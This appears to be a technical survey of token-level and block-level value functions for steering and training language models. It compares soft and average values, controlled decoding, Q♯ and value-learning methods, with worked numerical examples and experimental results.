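# Token-level and block-level value functions for aligning language models, implicit and explicit

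## What a value function scores in an unfinished response

A value function for a language model takes a prompt and an unfinished response and returns a number that estimates the reward the finished response will earn. Researchers use these estimates to align models, which means making their responses more helpful, safer or more often correct. The estimates can steer a model without changing its weights, or they can serve as a training signal for updating them. Both uses draw on ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward.

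### Tokens, preferences and rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes all the text so far as input and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw is a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, a factorisation that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, take as the starting point for their survey of decoding methods. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

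π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁),

where π stands for the language model. A prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far, so each factor is the probability of one token given the prefix before it.

This procedure does not favour responses that people want. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. A preference dataset holds prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) describes a pipeline in which labellers rank four to nine responses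 to a prompt. Each ranking is then split into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

A reward model turns these pairs into a number r(x, y) for any finished response. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time, and a response whose reward is 2 higher than the other's wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice. A reward learned this way therefore has no natural zero.

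Developers can do without the reward model when a program can check correctness. The program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs the generated code against its tests, and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

### One number for thousands of tokens

Both kinds of reward arrive only when the response is complete. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) define the reward as zero for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which receives the reward for the whole response. Working out which of the response's many tokens earned that reward is the credit assignment problem. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a response to an easy maths problem runs to about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000.

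A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sidesteps it. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same credit. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses as its motivating example a response that contains a mistake, later corrects it and ends with the right answer. Uniform credit reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

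A value function supplies the missing intermediate scores by estimating how the finished text will turn out. Running a reward model on half a response does not give these scores, because it evaluates only the text so far. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) gives an example from verse. The system had to finish a line in exactly ten syllables, ending on a rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" was already a reasonable next word, but the system produced "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A check on whether the text rhymes now would have favoured the early "clear".

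*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring partial text to steer Qwen3-1.7B at every token. ARGS applies a reward model directly to the partial text, while the other method uses a value model trained to predict the final reward from each prefix. Over 100 prompts, ARGS lowered the average helpfulness score from 1.81 to −9.57, and the value model raised it to 3.13. On a set of harmful prompts, both methods improved on the unsteered model's −6.47, ARGS to −3.51 and the value model to 12.99. The comparison is limited because the value model learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model while ARGS used a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and because another reward model, rather than people, scored the responses. But the difference in size alone doesn't easily explain why ARGS made helpfulness worse than no steering.

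### Value, Q-value and advantage

The precise definitions treat generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choices. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for language models. The state s is the prefix, the action a is the next token, and the new state is the old prefix with that token added to the end.

The value of a prefix is the expected final reward given that prefix,

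V(s) = E[ r(x, y) | s ],

where the average runs over all the ways a particular model might finish the response. That model is part of the definition. A half-written proof has a higher value if a strong model will complete it than if a weak one will. Manvi and colleagues accordingly divide the estimation problem in two: an accurate value depends on what earns reward for this prompt and on how the model tends to continue. With the reference model, the untuned model from which departures are measured, as the finisher, V is the average value; a second definition, the soft value, builds in the penalty that the next part of this section introduces. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V(s) is simply the probability of ending up correct.

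The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected final reward once token a has followed prefix s. The advantage is the gain over the current value:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose a model is partway through a maths problem and three next tokens are possible. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their Q-values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The value of the prefix is the weighted average, 0.6. The first token has an advantage of +0.2 and the other two −0.2 each. These advantages always average to zero when weighted by the reference model's probabilities. A steered model can therefore beat the reference model at this step only by moving probability towards tokens with positive advantage.

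In most decision problems Q and V are functions of different kinds. A robot that pushes a door may find it open or stuck, so the Q-value of pushing averages over several possible next states. Appending a token has one possible result, and no reward arrives along the way. Hence

Q(s, a) = V(s followed by a),

which Hu and colleagues use to rewrite token-level guidance entirely in terms of V. The practical gain is considerable: a single function on prefixes is enough. To compare candidate tokens, a program appends each in turn and scores the longer prefix.

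By the same identity, a token's advantage is the difference between two successive values. *OPPO* (2026), a method for token-level credit in reasoning, builds on the fact that these differences sum to the final reward minus the value at the start. Suppose a response ends correctly and its value moves from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and finally 1. The advantages are +0.2, −0.5, +0.7 and +0.1, which sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The −0.5 falls on the mistake and the +0.7 on its correction, whereas GRPO would give all four steps the same credit.

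Zhang points out a limit to this identity. When a model works as an agent, calling tools or browsing web pages, the environment adds its own text between the model's turns. The next state is then uncertain again, so the Q-value of an action has to average over the possible replies.

### The KL-penalised objective

Maximising reward alone tends to go wrong, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and some strange texts score well on it. Most alignment methods therefore charge the model for moving away from its reference model. The charge is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

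KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], summed over all responses y.

It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. It grows without limit as π puts probability on responses that π_ref makes almost impossible, which, as the post-training survey by Wang and colleagues explains, is what deters degenerate text. The full objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − η · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

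averaged over prompts, with responses y drawn from π. In words: earn as much reward as possible, minus η for each unit of divergence from the reference model. The penalty strength η sets the exchange rate. A large η keeps the model close to where it began, and as η approaches zero only the reward counts.

In a toy example of the trade-off between reward and divergence, a response is a single token, and the two candidates earn rewards 1 and 0 and each have probability 0.5 under the reference model. Raising the better token's probability to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the expected reward and 0.37 to the divergence, so at η = 1 the net gain is 0.03. Raising it only to 0.73 adds 0.23 to the expected reward and 0.11 to the divergence, for a net gain of 0.12. This is the best available at that η, so the optimal policy favours the better token but still sometimes picks the other.

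Many papers write β for η. Mudgal and colleagues instead multiply the reward term by a guidance strength λ, which gives the same trade-off when λ = 1/η. Hu and colleagues call that quantity β, so a larger β puts more weight on reward in their paper but less in papers where β means η.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence of a whole response splits into contributions from its tokens, and a method can apply the penalty token by token. Rafailov and colleagues include each token's share in its reward, so the Q-value is the value of the longer prefix plus that token's own term. Mudgal and colleagues pose a separate problem at each token, weighing the advantage of the next token against the divergence of the next-token probabilities. They note that this is more restrictive than the objective for whole responses.

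### How a value is obtained and where it acts

Methods differ first in where the number comes from. An explicit value function is a model trained to output a score for a prefix. An implicit value function involves no such model. It compares two language models, one tuned for the reward and one not, and measures how much more probable the tuned one makes the text so far:

η · log[ π_tuned(y₁ … yₜ | x) / π_ref(y₁ … yₜ | x) ].

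Intuitively, tuning raises the probability of text that tends to lead to reward, so the size of the rise is informative about value. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines the quantity as the value of the prefix minus the value of the prompt alone, which follows from the exact solution of the penalised objective. The tuned model is often trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs and no separate reward model.

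The methods also differ in where they apply the value function. Token-level guidance uses it to change the next token's probabilities before sampling. Block-level selection has the base model, the model being steered, write several candidate blocks of a few tokens or more, then keeps those with the highest value. When a block is the entire response, this becomes best-of-K, which samples K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-K needs no value function because the responses are already complete.

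| | Acts on each token | Acts on each block |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | FUDGE, by Yang and Klein: a classifier's prediction for each longer prefix reweights the next-token probabilities | Blockwise controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues: a trained prefix scorer picks one of K sampled blocks |
| Implicit | Emulated fine-tuning: the probability ratio of a tuned and an untuned model reweights a third model's next token | Weak-to-strong search: the same kind of ratio ranks blocks that a base model has sampled |

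The classification of the two implicit methods follows Liu and colleagues, and *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) groups them the same way. A method can fall into more than one cell. Integrated value guidance, for example, uses an implicit function on tokens and an explicit one on blocks.

Both explicit and implicit value functions can also be used in training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for learning from human feedback, trains an explicit value function called a critic alongside the language model and uses it to compute advantages. This takes a lot of memory because the language model, its reference, the reward model and the critic must all be loaded at once. *Se-DPO* (2026) takes the implicit approach, using the log-probability ratio at each token to measure how much credit that token should receive during preference training.

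### From attribute control to value functions

Both the explicit and implicit lines began in 2021 as ways to control attributes such as topic or tone, with no mention of a KL penalty. Yang and Klein's FUDGE trained small predictors of whether a finished text would have a given attribute. GPT-2 completed 44% of test couplets correctly with their guidance, 21% after fine-tuning, and none unaided. In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues tuned an "expert" on wanted text and an "anti-expert" on unwanted text, then multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by the ratio of the expert's to the anti-expert's. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13%, but the text lost some fluency. In 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) removed the separate reward model from preference training, and the first version of controlled decoding recast the FUDGE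 predictor as a value function for a KL-penalised objective. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues gave the implicit line its theory by showing that a DPO-trained model can be interpreted as a Q-function over tokens. Liu, Zhou and colleagues combined the two lines in integrated value guidance the same year. In 2026, much of the work concerns credit assignment in training. Manvi and colleagues improve explicit values by showing the critic other responses to the same prompt, and *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) examines when a probability ratio ranks next tokens by value. In work on steering, Hu and colleagues get their best trade-offs by guiding only 20% to 80% of tokens.

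## Two definitions of the value of an unfinished response

Papers on steering language models use the word "value" for two different quantities, sometimes with nearly the same symbol. In their work on controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues write V* for the average value, which is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the response unaided. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also put a star on V, but for the soft value, which is the highest expected reward a steered model can achieve from the prefix onwards after subtracting the KL penalty on every remaining token. Both values equal the reward once the response is finished, but before that they can rank the same two tokens in opposite orders.

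### Deriving the soft value

Suppose one token remains to be written after prefix s. Write sa for the prefix with token a appended, so that r(sa) is the reward of the finished response. The steered model needs next-token probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a) · r(sa) − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let Z be the reference model's average of exp(r(sa)/η) over the possible tokens, and let

π*(a) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(sa)/η) / Z.

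Solving this for r(sa) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

η ln Z − η · KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best choice, and it attains η ln Z, the soft value of s.

With two tokens left, the same argument works if V_soft(sa) takes the place of the reward. *PITA*, a method for steering a model with preference data, rests on this induction, and *PITA* (2025) carries it back from the end of the response to the start. The result is a set of recursive relations called the soft Bellman equations:

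Q_soft(s, a) = E[ V_soft(s′) ],

V_soft(s) = η ln Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q_soft(s, a)/η),

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/η).

The expectation in the first line runs over the possible next states s′. Plain text generation has only one, so Q_soft(s, a) is just V_soft(sa). Putting that into the second line and exponentiating both sides gives

exp(V_soft(s)/η) = Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(V_soft(sa)/η).

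The right-hand side is an ordinary average over the reference model's next token. The same equation holds for each longer prefix sa, so it can be substituted into itself, token after token, until every branch reaches a finished response. An average of averages is still an average, and what remains is

V_soft(s) = η ln E_ref[ exp(r/η) | s ].

Zhou and colleagues attribute this formula to earlier work and build their method on it. The formula is practical because it describes the best possible steered model using only continuations from the unsteered one, so the steered model doesn't have to be found first.

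The collapsed formula depends on the text being the only thing that changes. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Yifan Zhang, 2026) gives a minimal case where it fails. A model has a single possible action, after which a fair coin sets the reward to 1 or 0. No model can influence the coin, so the value is 0.5. The soft Bellman equations give 0.5 because they average over the next state before exponentiating. The collapsed formula gives 0.83 at η = 0.25, as if the model could bias the coin. For agents whose tools return unpredictable outputs, the soft Bellman equations are therefore still correct, but the collapsed formula overestimates the value.

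### The average value and the one-token objective

The average value has no exponential or logarithm:

V_avg(s) = E_ref[ r | s ].

In the one-token problem that Mudgal and colleagues pose, the next-token probabilities π should maximise

λ · [ Σ π(a) · V_avg(sa) − V_avg(s) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the bracket is the expected advantage of the next token. Their Theorem 2.1 states that the unique solution is

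π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(λ · V_avg(sa)).

The proof is sound and uses the rearrangement shown above, with the average value in place of the reward. But the objective describes steering one token and then sampling the rest of the response from the reference model. Controlled decoding steers every token, so this description is accurate only for the last one.

Zhang works out what the token-by-token solutions amount to when multiplied together. With λ = 1/η, the probability of a whole response is

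π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − V_avg(x))/η) ÷ (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

where Z_t is the reference model's average of exp(advantage/η) at the t-th token. The optimum for the whole response divides by one constant per prompt instead. The two distributions match only if the product of the Z's is the same for every response to the prompt, which is rarely so. Z_t is large where the next token matters a great deal to the reward, so the token-level rule marks down responses that pass through such points.

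*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sampling rule and makes a stronger claim for it. Its Proposition 3.1 states that guidance by average values solves the whole-response problem, which the paper defines as maximising reward under a cap on KL divergence. The derivation starts from the exact identity that a steered model's gain in expected reward over the reference model equals the expected sum of the advantages of the tokens it writes. It then optimises the probabilities at each position in isolation, ignoring that the choice of a token also determines which prefixes come next and therefore how much advantage later tokens can add. A two-token example is enough to show that the proposition fails in general.

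### A worked example

Take η = 0.25, so λ = 4. The response begins with token A or token B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After A, the reward is always 0.6. After B, the reward is 1 or 0 depending on the next token, and both outcomes are equally likely under the reference model.

The average values are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The soft value of A is also 0.6, because nothing about its reward is left to decide. For B it is

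0.25 · ln[ (e⁴ + e⁰)/2 ] = 0.25 · ln 27.8 ≈ 0.83.

Average-value guidance gives A a weight of e^(0.6 × 4) ≈ 11.0 and B a weight of e^(0.5 × 4) ≈ 7.4, so it picks B about 40% of the time. Soft-value guidance raises B's weight to 27.8 and picks B about 72% of the time.

| Guidance | Chance of B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
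| Average value | 40% | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Soft value | 72% | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Both methods behave identically after B because the next token finishes the response, and both values of a finished response equal its reward. Guidance raises the chance of the good continuation from 50% to 98%, so B is worth 0.98 minus a penalty of 0.15, which equals its soft value of 0.83. The average value of 0.5 is too low because it is what B would be worth if guidance stopped there.

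Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove that the loss from any suboptimal model is exactly η times its KL divergence from the optimal one. Here that divergence is 0.21, which explains the gap of about 0.05 between 0.69 and 0.74. Zhang's normalisers show where the loss comes from. After A, no choice affects the reward, so the normaliser is 1. After B, the two advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so the normaliser is (e² + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 3.8. Dividing by this normaliser reduces the odds of B against A from 2.5 to 0.67.

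As λ increases, the expected reward of average-value guidance peaks at about 0.75, near λ = 4, and then falls towards 0.6 as the model settles on A. Soft-value guidance at η = 0.5 reaches a slightly higher reward, 0.76, while staying closer to the reference model, with a divergence of only 0.19. This contradicts Han and colleagues' proposition, which implies that no model with so small a divergence could do better than average-value guidance.

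### When the two values agree

Zhang gives the exact relation between them:

V_soft(s) = V_avg(s) + η · KL(π_ref ‖ π*),

where the divergence is between the ways the two models would continue from s. The soft value is therefore never below the average value. The gap is small when the best steered model would continue much as the reference model does, either because η is large or because the continuations all earn similar rewards. For large η the gap is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2η. In the example the reward after B has a variance of 0.25, so at η = 5 the approximation gives a soft value of 0.525, which is right to three decimal places. At η = 0.25 it gives 1.0, well above the true 0.83.

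| η | Average value of B | Soft value of B | Chance of B, average-value guidance | Chance of B, soft-value guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 40.1% | 71.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 11.9% | 99.9% |

As η approaches zero, the average value stays the same, but the soft value approaches the highest reward that any continuation can reach, even if the reference model would rarely generate that continuation.

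A large gap between the two values does no harm if it is the same for every candidate token, because it cancels when the weights are turned into probabilities. The gap causes problems when one token leads to a predictable outcome and another leads to an uncertain one that later steering could turn into a good one.

Rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise are a special case. If p is the reference model's chance of finishing correctly, the average value is p and the soft value is

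η ln[ 1 + p · (e^(1/η) − 1) ].

The soft value rises with p, so both values rank tokens in the same order, and either can be computed from an accurate prediction of p. But they differ in how strongly they guide the choice of token. Suppose η = 0.1 and the reference model finds two tokens equally likely. On a hard problem, where their chances of success might be 2% and 1%, soft-value guidance makes the better token twice as likely as the other, while average-value guidance is too weak and makes it only 1.1 times as likely. On an easy problem, where the chances might be 80% and 40%, soft-value guidance still makes the better token about twice as likely, but average-value guidance is too strong and makes it 55 times as likely.

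As η shrinks further, the soft-value weight becomes proportional to p. Rohatgi and colleagues treat this limit as a separate problem, that of sampling from the reference model's responses conditional on their being correct. The exact rule then multiplies each token's probability by its average value, with no exponential, which is how FUDGE uses its classifier.

The same paper shows that greedy search, which always takes the highest-scoring token, can choose badly even when the average values are exact. In a 20-token version of the paper's example, the reference model writes zeros and ones at random. Any response that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0 and nothing otherwise, so its average value is 1/1024. Greedy search therefore starts with 1 and earns 1/512. Sampling each token in proportion to its reference probability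 times its average value starts with 0 a third of the time and, when it does, always earns the full reward, so its expected reward is just over a third.

### The dispute over controlled decoding

Zhou and colleagues argue that controlled decoding and value augmented sampling guide generation with the wrong quantity, and they use a small tree to support this. The left branch always earns 0.1. In the right branch, the reference model reaches a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets 0. The average values are therefore 0.1 and 0.05. As η approaches zero, average-value guidance always goes left and earns 0.1, while soft-value guidance always goes right and earns 1. The two methods also favor different branches at η = 0.1, the setting in most of their experiments, where the right branch has a soft value of 0.70.

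They also use the tree to argue that controlled decoding moves further from the reference model. If the reference model goes left with probability p_L and right with probability p_R, they give the limiting divergence as ln(1/p_L) for controlled decoding and ln(1/p_R) for the soft-value policy. But the figure for the soft-value policy covers only the first choice. Reaching the reward of 1 also requires a continuation of probability 0.05, which adds ln 20, about 3.0. Controlled decoding therefore has the larger divergence in this tree only when p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R. If the reference model goes left and right equally often, controlled decoding stays closer to it. Their argument about reward is correct without this condition.

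In their defence, Mudgal and colleagues explicitly limit their theorem to the one-token objective. They also note that their experiments measure KL divergence over whole responses, which favours rivals such as DPO that are trained on the whole-response objective. Their abstract is less precise, and describes sampling from "a solution to the RL objective", which is easy to misread. Han and colleagues can't use this defence because they claim the whole-response solution. However, their method assumes that the language model needs only small changes, and in that case the two values are nearly equal.

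The average value also performs better in practice than it does in the tree. Han and colleagues' method roughly matched best-of-128 on summarisation and chat. In Zhou and colleagues' own experiments, controlled decoding did about as well as the soft-value method on a path-finding puzzle, though it did worse on maths problems.

One likely reason is that the average value is easier to estimate. Zhang notes that a small η makes the exponential average sensitive to rare high rewards, and that applying the formula to a few sampled rewards underestimates the soft value on average. In the right branch of the tree, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten sampled continuations earns the reward of 1. Both estimates are then zero, which is too low by 0.05 for the average value and by 0.70 for the soft value at η = 0.1.

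The average value is also easier to reuse. It does not depend on η, so a developer can train one function and adjust λ afterwards. The soft value is specific to one η, unless the trained model predicts the whole distribution of rewards, as Zhou and colleagues' does. Average values for separate rewards can also be added together, which is not true of soft values in general. Han and colleagues add average values to steer for several qualities of a summary at once.

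The theoretical objection holds, but the size of the resulting loss depends on the task. The loss should be small when guidance is weak (large η) or when the candidate tokens leave the final reward about equally uncertain. It grows when η is small and the best responses require tokens after which the reference model usually fails.

### The same values at block boundaries

Neither definition mentions how the prefix was divided up while it was being written. Zhou and colleagues let an action be a token or a block of tokens, as do Rohatgi and colleagues, and the derivation goes through unchanged. If the reference model writes a block b after prefix s, then

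V_avg(s) = E_ref[ V_avg(sb) ] and exp(V_soft(s)/η) = E_ref[ exp(V_soft(sb)/η) ].

A function trained to estimate either value can therefore score prefixes at every token or only at the ends of blocks. Mudgal and colleagues use the same prefix scorer in both ways.

The choice of value matters less with longer blocks, because they leave fewer later choices that the average value doesn't account for. In the worked example, blocks of two tokens are complete responses, so the average value of each one is its reward. Reweighting those blocks by exp(V_avg/η) gives the optimal distribution and the full 0.74.

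Block-level selection depends only on how the candidates rank. With rewards of 1 and 0, exact average and soft values always select the same block. With graded rewards, they may select different blocks. In the worked example, if the candidates are the single tokens A and B, the average value selects A and the soft value selects B.

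## How explicit value functions are trained

Developers cannot compute either value exactly, because the reference model could finish almost any prefix in too many ways to enumerate. They instead use samples of complete responses, each with one reward. A value function needs a target for every prefix of a response, and a response often has hundreds of prefixes. Training methods differ in how they derive these targets from a single reward and in which model writes the responses.

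### Regression on the final reward

The simplest method labels every prefix of a response with the reward for the whole response. Yang and Klein trained FUDGE this way, using yes-or-no attributes. They labelled every prefix of each training text with the attribute of the full text, then trained a binary classifier on the prefixes. The 10 million texts they sampled from GPT-2 for the couplet experiment contained almost no correct couplets, so they trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and added the three log-probabilities together during generation.

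Mudgal and colleagues replaced the classifier's loss with squared error, so that the method could handle any numerical reward. For a response y with prefixes s₁, …, s_T, their CD-FUDGE loss is

½ Σ (V_θ(s_t) − r(x, y))², summed over t = 1, …, T,

where θ stands for the weights of the prefix scorer V_θ.

The errors from giving a mistake and its later correction the same target cancel on average. If the reference model finishes a prefix correctly 60% of the time, then on average 60% of that prefix's targets are ones and the rest are zeros, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, 0.6. Mudgal and colleagues prove more generally that if the base model wrote the responses, the gradient of this loss equals, on average, the gradient of the squared distance to the true average value. Their proof that training converges needs further assumptions about the shape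 of the loss, which may not hold for a neural network.

The drawback is that the targets are noisy. If outcomes are scored 0 or 1 and the average from a given prefix is 0.6, every target is off by 0.6 or 0.4. Sampling more responses per prompt helps mainly near the start of the response, because two responses to the same prompt usually diverge within a few tokens, and after that almost every prefix occurs only once in the data. The scorer therefore has to average across similar prefixes from different responses. A scorer large enough to memorise the data can fit the individual outcomes instead.

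The proof also fails if another model wrote the training responses. A value function trained with the same loss then estimates the expected reward when that other model finishes the text.

### Bootstrapped targets

CD-Q, the other recipe from Mudgal and colleagues, also estimates the average value but uses the scorer's own predictions as targets. The loss is again squared error, with the target

v_t = Σ π_ref(z | s_t) · V_θ(s_t z), summed over next tokens z, if the response is unfinished,

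v_t = r(x, y), if it is finished.

The score of a prefix should equal the average score one token later. The true average value satisfies this condition at every prefix. Each training step treats v_t as a constant and moves only the prediction V_θ(s_t) towards it.

With bootstrapping, only finished responses have informative targets at first. As the scorer learns those, prefixes one token shorter get useful targets too, and information about the reward spreads backwards through the response. Errors spread in the same way, and the targets shift whenever the scorer changes. Zhou and colleagues avoid bootstrapping for this reason, calling it notoriously unstable with deep networks. Mudgal and colleagues cite a modified procedure with a convergence proof but train with the simpler version.

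In return, each target averages over every possible next token instead of depending on one sampled ending. The responses can also come from any source, provided they have rewards and the reference model is available to supply next-token probabilities. Han and colleagues' value augmented sampling takes an intermediate course with TD(λ), a standard method whose targets mix the final reward with predictions at later prefixes. (This λ is unrelated to guidance strength.)

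Mudgal and colleagues compared the two losses on a task with a noise-free reward, the logarithm of the response's length. On finished responses, CD-Q's predictions followed the true lengths closely, while CD-FUDGE's scattered widely. CD-Q also did much better at choosing between blocks, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that the noise explains the difference.

This advantage disappeared when the reward came from human preferences. As a check, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* used both scorers to pick the preferred response in 1,500 pairs from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. On test pairs, CD-FUDGE was right 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, against 70.9% for the reward model that had supplied their training targets. The responses were complete, so the scorers had no future text to predict, and a perfect scorer would have matched the reward model. The scorers' margin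 over the 50% expected from guessing was only about three-fifths of the reward model's. Their accuracy on pairs from the training set was no higher, so memorisation is an unlikely cause. The paper attributes the gap to noisy training data. It describes the check as necessary but not sufficient, since a scorer could pass it and still misjudge unfinished text.

### Learning the whole reward distribution

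Estimating the soft value requires changing more than the target, because the soft value depends on the average of exp(r/η). For rewards between 0 and 1 at η = 0.1, exp(r/η) ranges from 1 to about 22,000, so the few highest rewards would dominate the squared error.

In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues train a model to predict how likely each final reward is, then compute the soft value from the prediction. If the reward is 1 or 0, the model only has to output a probability of success p̂, and the loss is cross-entropy:

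−r ln p̂ − (1 − r) ln(1 − p̂).

For graded rewards, the model divides the reward range into bins and assigns each a probability. The loss is the negative log probability of the bin containing the observed reward. Every label is an observed reward, so there is no bootstrapping.

The method is sensitive to errors in small probabilities. At η = 0.1, a prefix that can never succeed should get a weight of 1. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance of success, the weight becomes 23.

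Q♯ also changes how the data are collected. Each round has four steps:

1. The current guided model writes the beginning of a response, up to a randomly chosen token.
2. The reference model writes the rest, and a checker or reward model scores the result.
3. Every prefix from the switch onwards enters the dataset with that score.
4. The scorer trains on the data from all rounds so far.

The first step addresses a mismatch between training and controlled decoding. A scorer trained only on the reference model's responses may be accurate for the prefixes that model tends to write, but guidance leads generation towards other prefixes. The second step keeps the target fixed, because the soft value is defined by the reference model's continuations and doesn't change as the guidance improves. In PPO, by contrast, the critic's target changes as the model is trained.

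Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the scorer's architecture can represent the true reward distribution, the average shortfall from the optimal model goes to zero as the rounds continue. The speed of convergence depends on the reference model. When rewards are 1 or 0, the bound on this shortfall grows with 1/p, where p is the reference model's chance of success from a given prefix. The bound is therefore weakest on problems the reference model almost never solves, where the data contain almost no successes to learn from.

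The first experiment with Q♯ used star graphs, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives the list of edges and must write the path from the centre to a given goal. GPT-2 models trained on next-token prediction learn a shortcut: they pick a first node at random and follow its path to the end. With five paths, they succeed a fifth of the time. Q♯ and controlled decoding both raised accuracy to nearly 100%. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and RPO, a variant of DPO, did no better than the shortcut. DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it lowered the probability of correct and incorrect paths alike.

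The similar results for Q♯ and controlled decoding make sense because once the first node is right, the reference model follows the path correctly. The average and soft values of the first node are therefore both 1 for the right choice and 0 for the others. The experiment is weaker evidence for the data collection procedure, because the scorers trained on ready-made pairs of a correct path and a shortcut path and didn't have to discover the correct paths. DPO and RPO also had this kind of pair, so the contrast with those methods is still valid.

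For mathematics, the scorer was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and η was 0.1. The accuracy figures are for a single response per problem. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Reference model and test | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
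| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is more accurate in every row, but its lead over controlled decoding on GSM8K is only 0.6 points. The two methods differ much more in their KL divergence from the reference model, which is two to three times as large for controlled decoding.

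A small scorer can also guide a much larger model. With the 1B scorer, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, and with a 3B scorer it reached 64.1%. The older Llama 3 70B gained 0.8 points from the 1B scorer, or four problems out of 500. Its accuracy under majority voting over eight responses fell from 55.6% to 55.5%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested variations of the training procedure on validation problems. Training on every prefix after the switch, instead of only the first, added 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. Cross-entropy beat squared error by 0.9 and 2.0 points, and a second round of data added 1.2 and 1.1. These gains are about as large as Q♯'s lead over controlled decoding, which is usually trained with squared error on a fixed dataset. Some of that lead may come from estimating the same success probability better rather than from using the soft value.

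### Letting the guided model finish

In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also collect fresh data under guidance, but their guided model writes the whole response. They call the method iterative value refinement. In the first round, the base model writes four responses per prompt, and a scorer trains on them with the CD-FUDGE loss. In the second round, the guided model writes four new responses per prompt, and the scorer continues training on those.

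This changes what the scorer estimates. It approximates the average value after the first round, but after the second it approximates the expected reward when the guided model finishes the response. That expected reward can exceed the soft value because it leaves out the KL penalty for the remaining steering.

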